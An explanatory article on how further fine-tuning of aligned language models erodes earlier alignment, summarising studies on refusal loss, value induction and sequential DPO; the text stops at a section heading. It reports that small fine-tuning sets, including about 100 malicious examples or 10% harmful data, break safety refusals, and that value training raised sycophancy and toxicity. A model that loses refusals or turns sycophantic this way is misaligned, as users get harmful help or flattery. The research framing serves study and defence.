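# Updating an aligned language model with little data without losing the values it already has

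## What does it mean for an aligned model to forget its values?

An aligned language model is a text-generating system that its developers have trained to follow chosen norms, such as being helpful and honest and refusing requests for help with serious harm. Developers usually train the model further so that it writes better code, follows a norm nobody had thought of, or stops making a particular mistake. They often use only a few dozen to a few thousand new examples. This training changes the same numbers inside the model that produce the earlier good behaviour, and that behaviour sometimes fades, even when nothing in the new examples contradicts it. Machine-learning researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the branch of the field that tries to train one model on a sequence of tasks without it.

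Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 13 billion weights. The results may not carry over to large commercial systems, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020.

### From raw text to preferences

A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of examples, and repeats. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round is

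θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Nothing in this rule protects what earlier rounds achieved. It lowers the loss on the examples at hand, and that is all it does.

Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, applies the rule to books, websites and papers. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, that a model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but follows instructions poorly.

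Fine-tuning means further training of a model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs requests with good answers, and the loss is the same as before. Developers can also train a model on people's preferences between answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both methods to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors supplied the human judgements. The team used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. They then used reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to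 those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the procedure also made the model worse at several public tests of reading and translation, and the team recovered much of the lost performance by mixing in updates on ordinary pre-training text. Alignment training can therefore displace older learning even before anyone updates the aligned model.

Reinforcement learning can carry a model a long way from where it began, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for distance:

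maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. For models P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over outputs drawn from P, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. For example, if P refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9, Q refuses it with probability 0.5, and both give the same answer when they don't refuse, then KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

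*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to pursue this objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) each training example is a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and the loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ(β h) ]

h = [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

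Here h measures how much wider the gap between the two answers is under the current model than under the reference model, and training rewards the model for widening it. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and rises with h, so the loss falls as h grows. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs where h is still low. DPO remains in wide use. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred open models, reports a DPO stage with more than 200,000 preference pairs and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that used it.

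Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the size that GPT-3 uses, holds about 151 million numbers. At a rank of 2 (the rank is the smaller dimension of B and A), B and A together hold about 49,000. B starts at zero, so at first the addition changes nothing. A model with frozen weights can still forget, because its output depends on the sum of W₀ and the addition, and a small addition in the wrong place can undo what W₀ does well alone.

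### Two tasks, one set of weights

The worry predates language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums involving the number one until it got them right, then trained it on sums involving the number two. The network quickly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

A model forgets because the same weights serve both the old task and the new one. If the weights never change, the model keeps all its old behaviour but learns nothing, and if they can change freely, it fits the new data but keeps the old behaviour only where the two are compatible. Researchers call keeping old behaviour stability and learning new behaviour plasticity. Most work on continual learning aims to get more of one without losing too much of the other.

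Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, put the updating of an aligned model in these terms. Alignment is task 1, with its dataset D₁ and loss L₁, and training on it yields weights θ₁. The update is task 2, with dataset D₂ and loss L₂. The aim is to find new weights θ₂ for which

L₂(θ₂) is low, while L₁(θ₂) ≈ L₁(θ₁)

Plain fine-tuning minimizes only the new task's loss, L₂, and any change in the old loss, L₁, is a by-product. A single small step changes L₁ by roughly −η (∇L₁ · ∇L₂), where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the update helps the old task as well. If they point in opposing directions, improving on the new task makes the old one worse. If they are at right angles, one small step leaves the old loss almost unchanged, though thousands of such steps can still increase it.

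Continual-learning methods make the update account for the old data, D₁, as well as the new data. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights or outputs, and elastic weight consolidation is the best-known example. Replay mixes stored examples from D₁ into the update.

All of this uses L₁ as an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. L₁ is an average over D₁, which is only a sample of the situations where the model should behave well. L₁ can stay the same while the model gets worse on some prompts and better on others, or while it gets worse in situations that D₁ doesn't cover.

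### What researchers measure when they measure values

A person's values are, roughly, beliefs about what matters, but researchers who experiment on language models make no claim about belief. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines a value as a behavioural trait that a model can express in the text it generates. Its fifteen values include honesty, empathy, privacy and humour, as well as deception and violence, which the researchers included to study the effect on safety. They had a language model label the values in answers from four public preference datasets, then asked human annotators to check 100 examples per value. Annotators confirmed 99% of the labels for violence and 84% for honesty, but only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues attribute the low figure for empathy to people expecting it from every chatbot and so marking it only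 when it stands out. That seems plausible, but it also means that the labels alone add considerable uncertainty to any reported rise or fall in empathy.

Alssum and colleagues count refusals, defining a safe model as one that declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) measures preferences between answers. It takes pairs of existing answers and computes how probable each one is under the model, without having the model write anything, so a change in the scores may not show up in conversation.

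Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not human values in any broader sense. An update that preserves InstructGPT's values therefore preserves that group's preferences.

Three measures recur in the experiments.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. Alssum and colleagues report a rate of 66% for a safety-aligned Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights after they fine-tuned it on school mathematics.

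Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses 14 of 100 harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, has an over-refusal rate of 14%. Neither this rate nor the attack success rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

The reward margin, βh in the DPO loss, measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than a fixed reference model does. If the gap in log-probability between the two answers was 2 in the reference and is 9 in the trained model, and β is 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (9 − 2) = 0.7. A margin of zero means that the trained model favours the preferred answer exactly as much as the reference did, not that it gives the two answers equal probability. In one run by Bhandari and colleagues, on a Llama model with 8 billion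 weights, the average margin for harmless answers was 0.925 after training on harmlessness and 0.707 after later training on helpfulness. By this measure, the model lost about a quarter of the gain.

### What an update is for, and how it goes wrong

Whether a change in old behaviour counts as damage depends on what the update was meant to do. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes updates to skills from updates to values and preferences. It divides the second kind into updates that reflect shifts in what society approves of and updates that add new groups or new types of value.

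The simplest case is adding a new skill. Suppose a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads 5,000 mathematics problems to get a model that solves them. Nobody wants the model's norms to change, so all of L₁ should stay the same. Adding a value is harder. If a developer has trained a model for safety and now wants it to be more faithful to its sources too, L₁ should still stay the same, but the new examples concern the same sort of conduct as the old ones, so the two are more likely to interact. Replacing a value requires changing the formula itself. If a law or a social norm has changed, the loss should rise on the part of D₁ that embodies the outdated norm and stay the same on the rest, and someone has to identify that part.

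Old behaviour can simply fade although the new data do not contradict it. Chen and colleagues call this alignment forgetting, and set it apart from alignment conflict, in which two norms that are both in force cannot both be satisfied. New data can also contradict the old training outright, as when someone slips harmful requests with obliging answers into a dataset. Alssum and colleagues tried both clean and contaminated data on their Llama 2 model:

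| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate, clean data | Attack success rate, 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
| Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

When the training data is clean, the damage to a model's refusals varies greatly with the dataset. Training on film reviews left refusals mostly intact, but training on mathematics did not. Once a tenth of the examples contradicted the alignment training, refusals collapsed in every case. A method that copes with fading on clean data may therefore fail on contradictory data, and a test on one harmless dataset is weak evidence of how the method will perform on another.

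An update can also add a trait that nobody asked for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a DPO stage more than doubled how often a model sycophantically agreed with the user. Most of the increase came from pairs in which a large model had written every preferred answer and a much smaller model every rejected one. Arora and colleagues found something similar when they trained models for one value at a time. Training for any of the fifteen values made the models' language more human-like and made the models more validating and sycophantic. If D₁ contains nothing about sycophancy, checking L₁ will not catch this, because L₁ can stay the same while the model becomes more sycophantic.

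### Why not train again on everything?

A developer with all the old and new examples could mix them and repeat the training from the start. But this is expensive, which is why Wu and colleagues describe large models as unsuited to frequent retraining. Chen and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to repeat the whole alignment procedure each time a regulation changes or somebody discovers a new failure that needs a targeted correction. The developer may also lack the old examples. Privacy rules may forbid keeping them, and the standard continual-learning set-up, as Wu and colleagues define it, gives access only to the current task's data.

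So data can be short on the new side, on the old side, or on both.

Suitable examples for teaching new values are scarce. A values dataset, a set of examples chosen to teach a particular value or norm, takes effort to assemble even from public material. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) drew on six large public preference collections and obtained 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, but had to drop the other values on its list because too few public examples expressed them. Arora and colleagues built subsets ranging from 66,509 examples for empathy down to 637 for violence. These sets are small compared with the 200,000 pairs used for Jais 2, and a recently written norm may start with a few dozen examples.

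Training on fewer examples usually means fewer training steps, so the weights move less. But a few dozen examples are compatible with many different changes to a model, only some of which preserve its old behaviour, and the examples do not determine which change training will produce. A small dataset is also not necessarily safe. Alssum and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which around 100 deliberately malicious examples were enough to break a model's safety constraints.

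The amount of old data, D₁, that is still available varies. In the experiments of Alssum and colleagues, the provider aligned its model with 10,000 safety examples and kept 250 of them to use during the mathematics update, or as few as 50 in one test. Other methods use none of D₁. For many people that is the only option, since anyone who downloads an open model gets its weights but usually little or none of the data used to align it.

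## Does teaching a model one value change its others?

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, made an early attempt to teach language models a chosen set of values, using only 80 examples. They worked with GPT-3 models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They picked eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position they wanted a model to take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 70 questions on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten on topics where the models had done badly ("What makes a person beautiful?"). A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, working from outlines for the ten harder ones. Solaiman and Dennison checked the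 other 70 answers against their positions and edited them. After testing the fine-tuned models, they improved the dataset once and trained again.

Each model then answered new questions on the eight topics. Three human raters, who did not know which model had written an answer, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position. An automatic classifier estimated how likely a reader was to find the answer toxic. For comparison, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned a second set of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Training on the values dataset raised the human ratings and lowered toxicity, most of all in the largest model. The comparison models were less toxic than the original models but more toxic than those trained on the values dataset, so part of the reduction came from training on clean prose.

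After values training, most capability scores of the 175-billion-weight model stayed within 1% of the original. But the experiment could not show whether the training damaged earlier alignment, because the models came straight from pre-training and had none. All the test questions concerned the eight topics, and none of the measures counted refusals, over-refusal or flattery. Solaiman and Dennison did find side effects when they had each model complete phrases such as "She was very" 800 times and looked for the most common descriptive word for each social group. Many derogatory words disappeared, but new associations replaced them. The largest values-trained model most often linked Muslims with "heterosexual", and some smaller ones still linked them with terrorism.

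### Fifteen values, one at a time

Arora and colleagues tested directly what else changes when a model learns one value. To build a dataset for honesty, for example, they collected every pair of answers in which their labelling model found honesty in only one answer. If the original dataset marked the honest answer as worse, they swapped the two so that training always rewarded honesty. They swapped 17,197 of the 31,483 honesty pairs and 407 of the 637 violence pairs. Some of the source datasets record people's preference for harmless answers, so training on swapped pairs may undo some of what the model learned earlier, whatever the target value is.

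Arora and colleagues used DPO and LoRA to train eight open models, with a separate copy of each model for each value. Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (13 billion) were each used in three versions, which had been through pre-training only, supervised fine-tuning only, or full alignment training. Mistral Nemo (12 billion) was used in the pre-trained and fully aligned versions. They tested this value training alone, a system prompt alone, and both together. The system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the conversation, told the model to express the value. Every model wrote 6,360 texts on 212 political issues, and the labelling model recorded which values appeared. The figures below are the percentage of texts that expressed the target value, averaged over the fifteen values.

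| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, pre-trained only | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1, supervised fine-tuning only | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, aligned | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
| OLMo 2, aligned | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

In the aligned models, the prompt caused nearly all of the intended change. Arora and colleagues measured most of the side effects with the prompt and training combined, so those measurements don't show how much came from the training. That matters for studying forgetting, because only the training's contribution remains when a developer removes the prompt.

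Related values tended to appear together. Models trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, those for justice also expressed fairness, and those for honesty also expressed respect and transparency. Some of this is because the labels overlap in meaning and the labelling model could give one text several of them, not because a second value changed. Understanding, respect, empathy and inclusivity were also among the five most common values for almost every target, including violence, so they probably reflect how these models write about politics.

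Values with more training data did not necessarily appear in more texts. With prompting and training combined, justice appeared in about half of the texts after training on 3,590 pairs, while creativity appeared in 22% after training on 30,779. After deception training, deception became the most common value in the pre-trained models, but it didn't reach the top five in the models with supervised or alignment training, where transparency and accountability were the most common. A developer who looked only at those texts might conclude that the deception training had not affected the aligned models.

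Refusals followed a different pattern. Arora and colleagues gave every model 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, and had another language model judge whether it complied. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models. Those trained for deception or violence refused less often, and those trained for creativity showed the largest drop. A model trained to be creative may refuse less because it treats a harmful request as a writing task, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

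These results explain how Arora and colleagues can write in their abstract that positive values increase safety, yet warn in their ethics section that even positive or neutral values can reduce safety or make models seem more human. Empathy, honesty and legality increased safety, as the abstract states. Creativity, which they class as neutral, reduced it. The unwanted effect of the positive values was more human-like language.

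It is harder to tell which models became safer, because the refusal figures are averages over all eight. Three of the eight had only pre-training, so they had no refusal training to lose. A higher refusal rate in those three would mean that they had learned to refuse, not that they had retained earlier training. The average could also rise even if refusal rates fell in one or two of the aligned models.

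Arora and colleagues measured the rise in human-like language with AnthroBench, which tests for fourteen behaviours, from claims about childhood memories to statements of emotion. The rise was most consistent for expressions of empathy and for validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate). Across the models, training for empathy also increased claims of sentience. After training for humour, the aligned Mistral model claimed to have a physical body. Talk of desires, which was common to begin with, was the only behaviour that declined.

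The paper concludes from the validation scores that the models became more sycophantic. The scores are indirect evidence because validation includes both flattery, such as endorsing a false claim because the user made it, and responses that aren't flattery, such as telling a bereaved user that grief is normal.

Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have noticed nothing. Arora and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which training a model for warmth, on answers that GPT-4 had rewritten, raised sycophancy and error rates. They suspect that their own data did less harm because its creators had designed it to improve question answering.

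### Schwartz's values and harmful text

Other experiments take their values from psychology. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values distinguishes ten, in four groups:

- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- self-enhancement: achievement and power
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- self-transcendence: benevolence (care for people close to us) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature)

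Schwartz arranged ten values in a circle, with compatible ones near each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. A person's value profile is the importance they give to each value.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained a separate copy of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights for each of 154 such profiles. Fourteen extreme profiles rated a single value, or one of the four groups, at 6 and everything else at 1. The other 140 came from real people in the European Social Survey, chosen because they resembled the extreme ones. The training data was about 8,000 short arguments on social issues, labelled with the values behind them. Each model learned first to write arguments that fitted its profile and then to predict how far it would agree with statements about values.

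Choi and colleagues gave the models 3,000 incomplete sentences likely to draw out toxic text, and 17,700 more that began by describing a person from a disfavoured group. They compared the average result for the 154 models with those of the original model, models fine-tuned on other tasks, and a model given the profile only in its prompt.

| Training | Probability of toxic text | Negative about the group |
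|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Following instructions (the Alpaca dataset) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Correcting grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Summarising dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| None, value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Value profile | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Training on value profiles produced by far the most toxic text, even though the arguments themselves contained little toxicity. A toxicity classifier scored only five of the more than 8,000 samples above 50%, and none above 70%.

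Arora and colleagues found higher refusal rates, largely because the two groups taught different things. Arora and colleagues rewarded one value and left the rest alone, whereas a Schwartz profile also lowers some values. In 12 of the 14 extreme profiles, benevolence gets the lowest rating. The 140 real profiles resemble the extreme ones, so the average in the table covers lopsided profiles, many of which give the most weight to power, pleasure or excitement. Models taught these profiles would probably write less politely than a model trained for empathy.

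The tests differ too. Continuing an offensive sentence in an offensive way is not the same as failing to refuse a request. Choi and colleagues list their starting model as not fine-tuned, so it had no learned refusals, while most of the models Arora and colleagues used had been through supervised or alignment training. The training methods also differ. Choi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on arguments, and Arora and colleagues used DPO on chatbot answers. Neither group tried the other's method on its own data, so it is unknown how much the choice of method contributes.

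Where the two studies overlap, they agree that the effect on safety depends heavily on which value a developer teaches. Choi and colleagues also used 1,030 harmful instructions, sorted by type of harm, and found significant correlations between particular values and particular harms. They relate these correlations to research on people, which links approval of violence between individuals to valuing power and stimulation, and disapproval to valuing universalism and security. When they prompted models to disregard the values linked to harm, the models' answers became safer, although the prompt didn't ask for safety. This worked on the original model as well as on the trained ones.

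### The Value Alignment Tax

A developer comparing two ways of teaching a value needs to know how large the side effects of each are for the same improvement. Chen and Shen (2026) offer a way to measure this in *Value Alignment Tax*. They had language models write 264 everyday scenes set in twelve countries and, for each scene, actions that express or suppress 56 narrow values, for a total of 29,568 actions. They group the 56 values into Schwartz's ten. A model rates each action from 1 to 5 before and after an intervention. Chen and Shen convert the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and reverse the sign for actions that suppress the value, so a higher score always means stronger support for it.

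The gain on the target value v is the change in its average score. For any other value w, the side effect per unit of gain is

GND_v(w) = (average change in w) / |gain on v|

Chen and Shen call this the gain-normalised deviation. Suppose training a model to value security raises its security score from 0.30 to 0.50 and lowers its self-direction score by 0.05. The deviation for self-direction is −0.05/0.20, or −0.25. A second method also lowers self-direction by 0.05 but raises security by only 0.10. Its deviation is −0.5, which means it lowers self-direction twice as much for each point of security gained.

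Averages can hide side effects that cancel out. In four scenes, let the score for security rise by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and let the score for self-direction change by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Self-direction has not changed on average, so its deviation is zero. Yet it fell exactly where security rose most. To detect this, Chen and Shen compute the rank correlation R_uw between the changes in every two values u and w across scenes, which here is −1. The Value Alignment Tax proper combines these correlations:

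VAT(u) = √( Σ_w R_uw² )

nVAT, a figure for the whole system, is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, divided by the square root of the number of values. Neither formula includes the gain. Squaring removes the sign, so a value that improves along with the target adds as much to the tax as one that gets worse. Chen and Shen intend this because they count any change the developer didn't ask for as a loss of control.

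They steered DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 (4 billion weights) with prompts containing two, four or eight example decisions. They fine-tuned only Qwen3, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both with LoRA. In one example of a side effect, set at a crowded health fair, the model before steering offered to guide families to the right service and watch their children. After prompts meant to suppress power as a value, it waited quietly and left the families to manage alone. The steering had reduced its helpfulness along with its tendency to take charge.

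Chen and Shen's main finding is that similar gains can come with different levels of coordinated side effects, which they measure as nVAT. In one DPO run meant to suppress power, two checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) had gains of 0.105 and 0.109 but nVAT values of 0.134 and 0.158. (A negative gain would mean that the intervention failed.) They also conclude that DPO causes more coordinated side effects than supervised fine-tuning does, but their averages across checkpoints only partly support this.

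| Aim | DPO: gain | DPO: nVAT | Supervised: gain | Supervised: nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress power | 0.093 | 0.135 | −0.011 | 0.118 |
| Suppress hedonism | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Suppress stimulation | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.110 |
| Strengthen security | −0.148 | 0.121 | −0.118 | 0.101 |

When the target value was power, supervised fine-tuning had a lower tax than DPO but produced no gain. For stimulation, it produced three times the gain of DPO at the same tax. Both methods weakened support for security, which they were meant to strengthen.

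The size of the tax is also hard to interpret. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the printed formula can't give less than 1 if it includes those self-correlations. The reported figures are below 1, so the self-correlations must have been left out. In that case, an nVAT of 0.12 across ten values means a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values, which is weak. Across the prompting experiments with these four aims, nVAT stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 while the gain ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. Since nVAT hardly changed with the size of the intervention, it may partly reflect noise in the ratings.

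Chen and Shen do find patterns in the correlations. Conformity, tradition and security often have the highest tax, and the high-tax values are near each other on Schwartz's circle. Values with a high tax also show larger jumps in individual ratings. But the tax and the jumps both come from the same ratings, so the link between them is not independent evidence that a high tax leads to harm.

### Forgetting, or values that move together?

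If a model trained for creativity refuses less often, the training may have disturbed the weights behind its refusals, which would be forgetting. Alternatively, creativity and compliance may be linked in the model, so that increasing one also increases the other. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) takes the second view and treats a model's expressed values as causally related. An extreme case of one change spreading to other behavior is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

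Prompting helps separate the two explanations because it doesn't change the weights, so it cannot cause forgetting. Chen and Shen found that couplings between values were about as strong under prompting as under training. On Qwen, training gave somewhat higher nVAT than prompting for power and hedonism, and about the same or slightly lower nVAT for security and stimulation. The withdrawn helper at the health fair also came from a prompt. These results are evidence that the values are related, but the evidence is weak because the correlations are so small. nVAT also would not detect the simplest kind of forgetting, a loss of similar size in every scene, because such a shift does not affect rank correlations. The gain-normalised deviation would detect it, but the main results consist of gains and correlations.

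The refusal results of Arora and colleagues also fit the idea of related values. Refusals rose after training on legality or honesty and fell after training on violence or deception. Forgetting alone would not explain the rise. Validation, however, increased after training on any of the fifteen values, including deception, so the meaning of the value is very unlikely to be the cause. The fifteen datasets came from the same four collections of chatbot answers, and a conversational style shared by those answers could have caused the increase.

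In experiments by Choi and colleagues, training models on value profiles raised the probability of toxic text to 30.9%, while putting a profile in the prompt left it almost unchanged, at 17.7%. The trained models also matched their profiles more closely on a questionnaire, so they may have been more toxic because they expressed the values more strongly. The models had no earlier alignment training, so forgetting it cannot explain the increase.

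Most of the side effects in these studies seem to result from related values or shared data, and little of the evidence demonstrates forgetting. The experiment that could demonstrate it would fine-tune one copy of an aligned model on a values dataset and another on an equal amount of neutral text, then compare both copies' refusals with the original's, with all prompts removed. No one here ran it. Solaiman and Dennison had the neutral text but no aligned model, and Arora and colleagues had aligned models but reported refusals with the prompt in place. The models in all of these studies were also taught their target in a single round of training, not several preferences in sequence.

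Teaching a model one value need not change related values much, at least in its survey answers. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on survey questions about Schwartz's values. They set the answers for one target value to 1, the lowest rating on a six-point scale, and kept each model's own earlier answers for the other nine. On new questions, the target fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 points, or 0.07 to 0.23 points per point of change in the target. Including the old answers in the training data probably helped to keep the other values stable, but it is impossible to say how much without a run that left them out.

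The models' behavior did not always match their survey answers. Training against conformity lowered the ratings they gave it, but did not shift their verdicts on real interpersonal disputes from Reddit in the expected direction. Nie and colleagues also had the models play text adventures that count ethical violations. Training against achievement reduced violations in all three models. Training against power reduced them in Qwen3 and Falcon3 but increased them in Llama 3.1.

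## Are earlier preferences lost when new ones are taught after them?

Developers often add preferences one after another. Bhandari and colleagues tested how a second round of preference training affects what a model learned in the first. They used DPO and LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an aligned model with 8 billion weights, on one objective and then on another, and repeated this in the reverse order. They did this with four public datasets, for a total of eight runs. After each round, they scored the model on both objectives with pairs of answers kept out of training.

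They chose the datasets to cover different relations between the two objectives:

- **HH-RLHF** has separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each round used up to 9,000. Fewer than 1% of the prompts overlap and no pair has opposite labels in the two sets, so the objectives do not contradict each other outright.
- **HelpSteer2** supplied 2,229 pairs for verbosity, where the more detailed answer wins, and 1,878 for coherence.
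- **PKU-SafeRLHF** also covers harmlessness and helpfulness, with up to 9,000 pairs each. Many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer, which makes the preference easy to learn.
- **UltraFeedback** supplied 7,000 pairs each for instruction following and honesty, which reward much the same answers.

### One reference for training, another for scoring

Bhandari and colleagues used the model at the start of each training round as that round's reference, so the second round's reference was the model produced by the first. For scoring, they always used the original Llama model as the reference.

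The difference matters, as one pair of answers shows. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, a gap of −2. After harmlessness training the figures are −38 and −41, a gap of 3. After helpfulness training they are −39 and −40, a gap of 1. With β at 0.3, the value in these experiments, the reward margins are

after round 1: 0.3 × (3 − (−2)) = 1.5

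after round 2: 0.3 × (1 − (−2)) = 0.9

The second round removed 40% of the gain, but the model still favours the harmless answer more than the original did. If the second score used the first-round model as its reference, the margin would be 0.3 × (1 − 3) = −0.6. A reader could easily take this negative margin to mean that the model is worse than the original.

Bhandari and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of pairs with a margin above zero, counting ties as half. The original model scores 50% by definition. The table gives both measures for the objective each model learned first.

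| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin of the first objective, before and after round 2 | Accuracy, before and after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
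| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness removed more than two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness, while the reverse order removed a quarter of the gain in harmlessness. Neither earlier preference fell back to its original level, so the loss was partial, not catastrophic forgetting. On UltraFeedback, the earlier preference grew stronger in both orders.

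Teaching harmlessness before helpfulness gave better final results on both HH-RLHF objectives than the reverse order. The final margins were 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness, compared with 0.609 and 0.228 when helpfulness was taught first. But the paper lists a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Pairs that move in opposite directions

In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that began with helpfulness, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Ten invented pairs show how both can happen. Before the second round, seven pairs have a margin of 1.5 and three have −1.4, so the average is 0.63 and the accuracy is 70%. Afterwards, six have a margin of 4 and four have −3, so the average rises to 1.2 but the accuracy falls to 60%. Large gains on some pairs outweigh losses on others, so someone who saw only the average would report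 an improvement.

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs by measuring the gap between the two answers in average log-probability per token, without a reference model. After the HH-RLHF model had learned harmlessness and then helpfulness, this gap was wider than before for 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs and narrower for most of the rest. The average harmlessness margin therefore fell by a quarter even though the model's preference grew stronger on nearly half the pairs.

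The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model forgot anything. Coherence training lowered the average reward margin for verbosity, but the per-token measure for verbosity improved on average and in 60.9% of pairs. Answer length is a likely reason. The paper's reward margin adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so long answers weigh more. The answers in a verbosity pair differ in length almost by design.

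Bhandari and colleagues then split the pairs into four equal groups by how strongly the model favoured the right answer after the first round. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the strongest group lost the most (0.093 per token) and the weakest lost nothing. Some of this loss is expected because pairs that score unusually high on one measurement tend to score closer to the average on the next. That tendency cannot explain the results on UltraFeedback, where the strongest pairs gained the most, by 0.805 in one order and 1.027 in the other.

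### Updates at right angles

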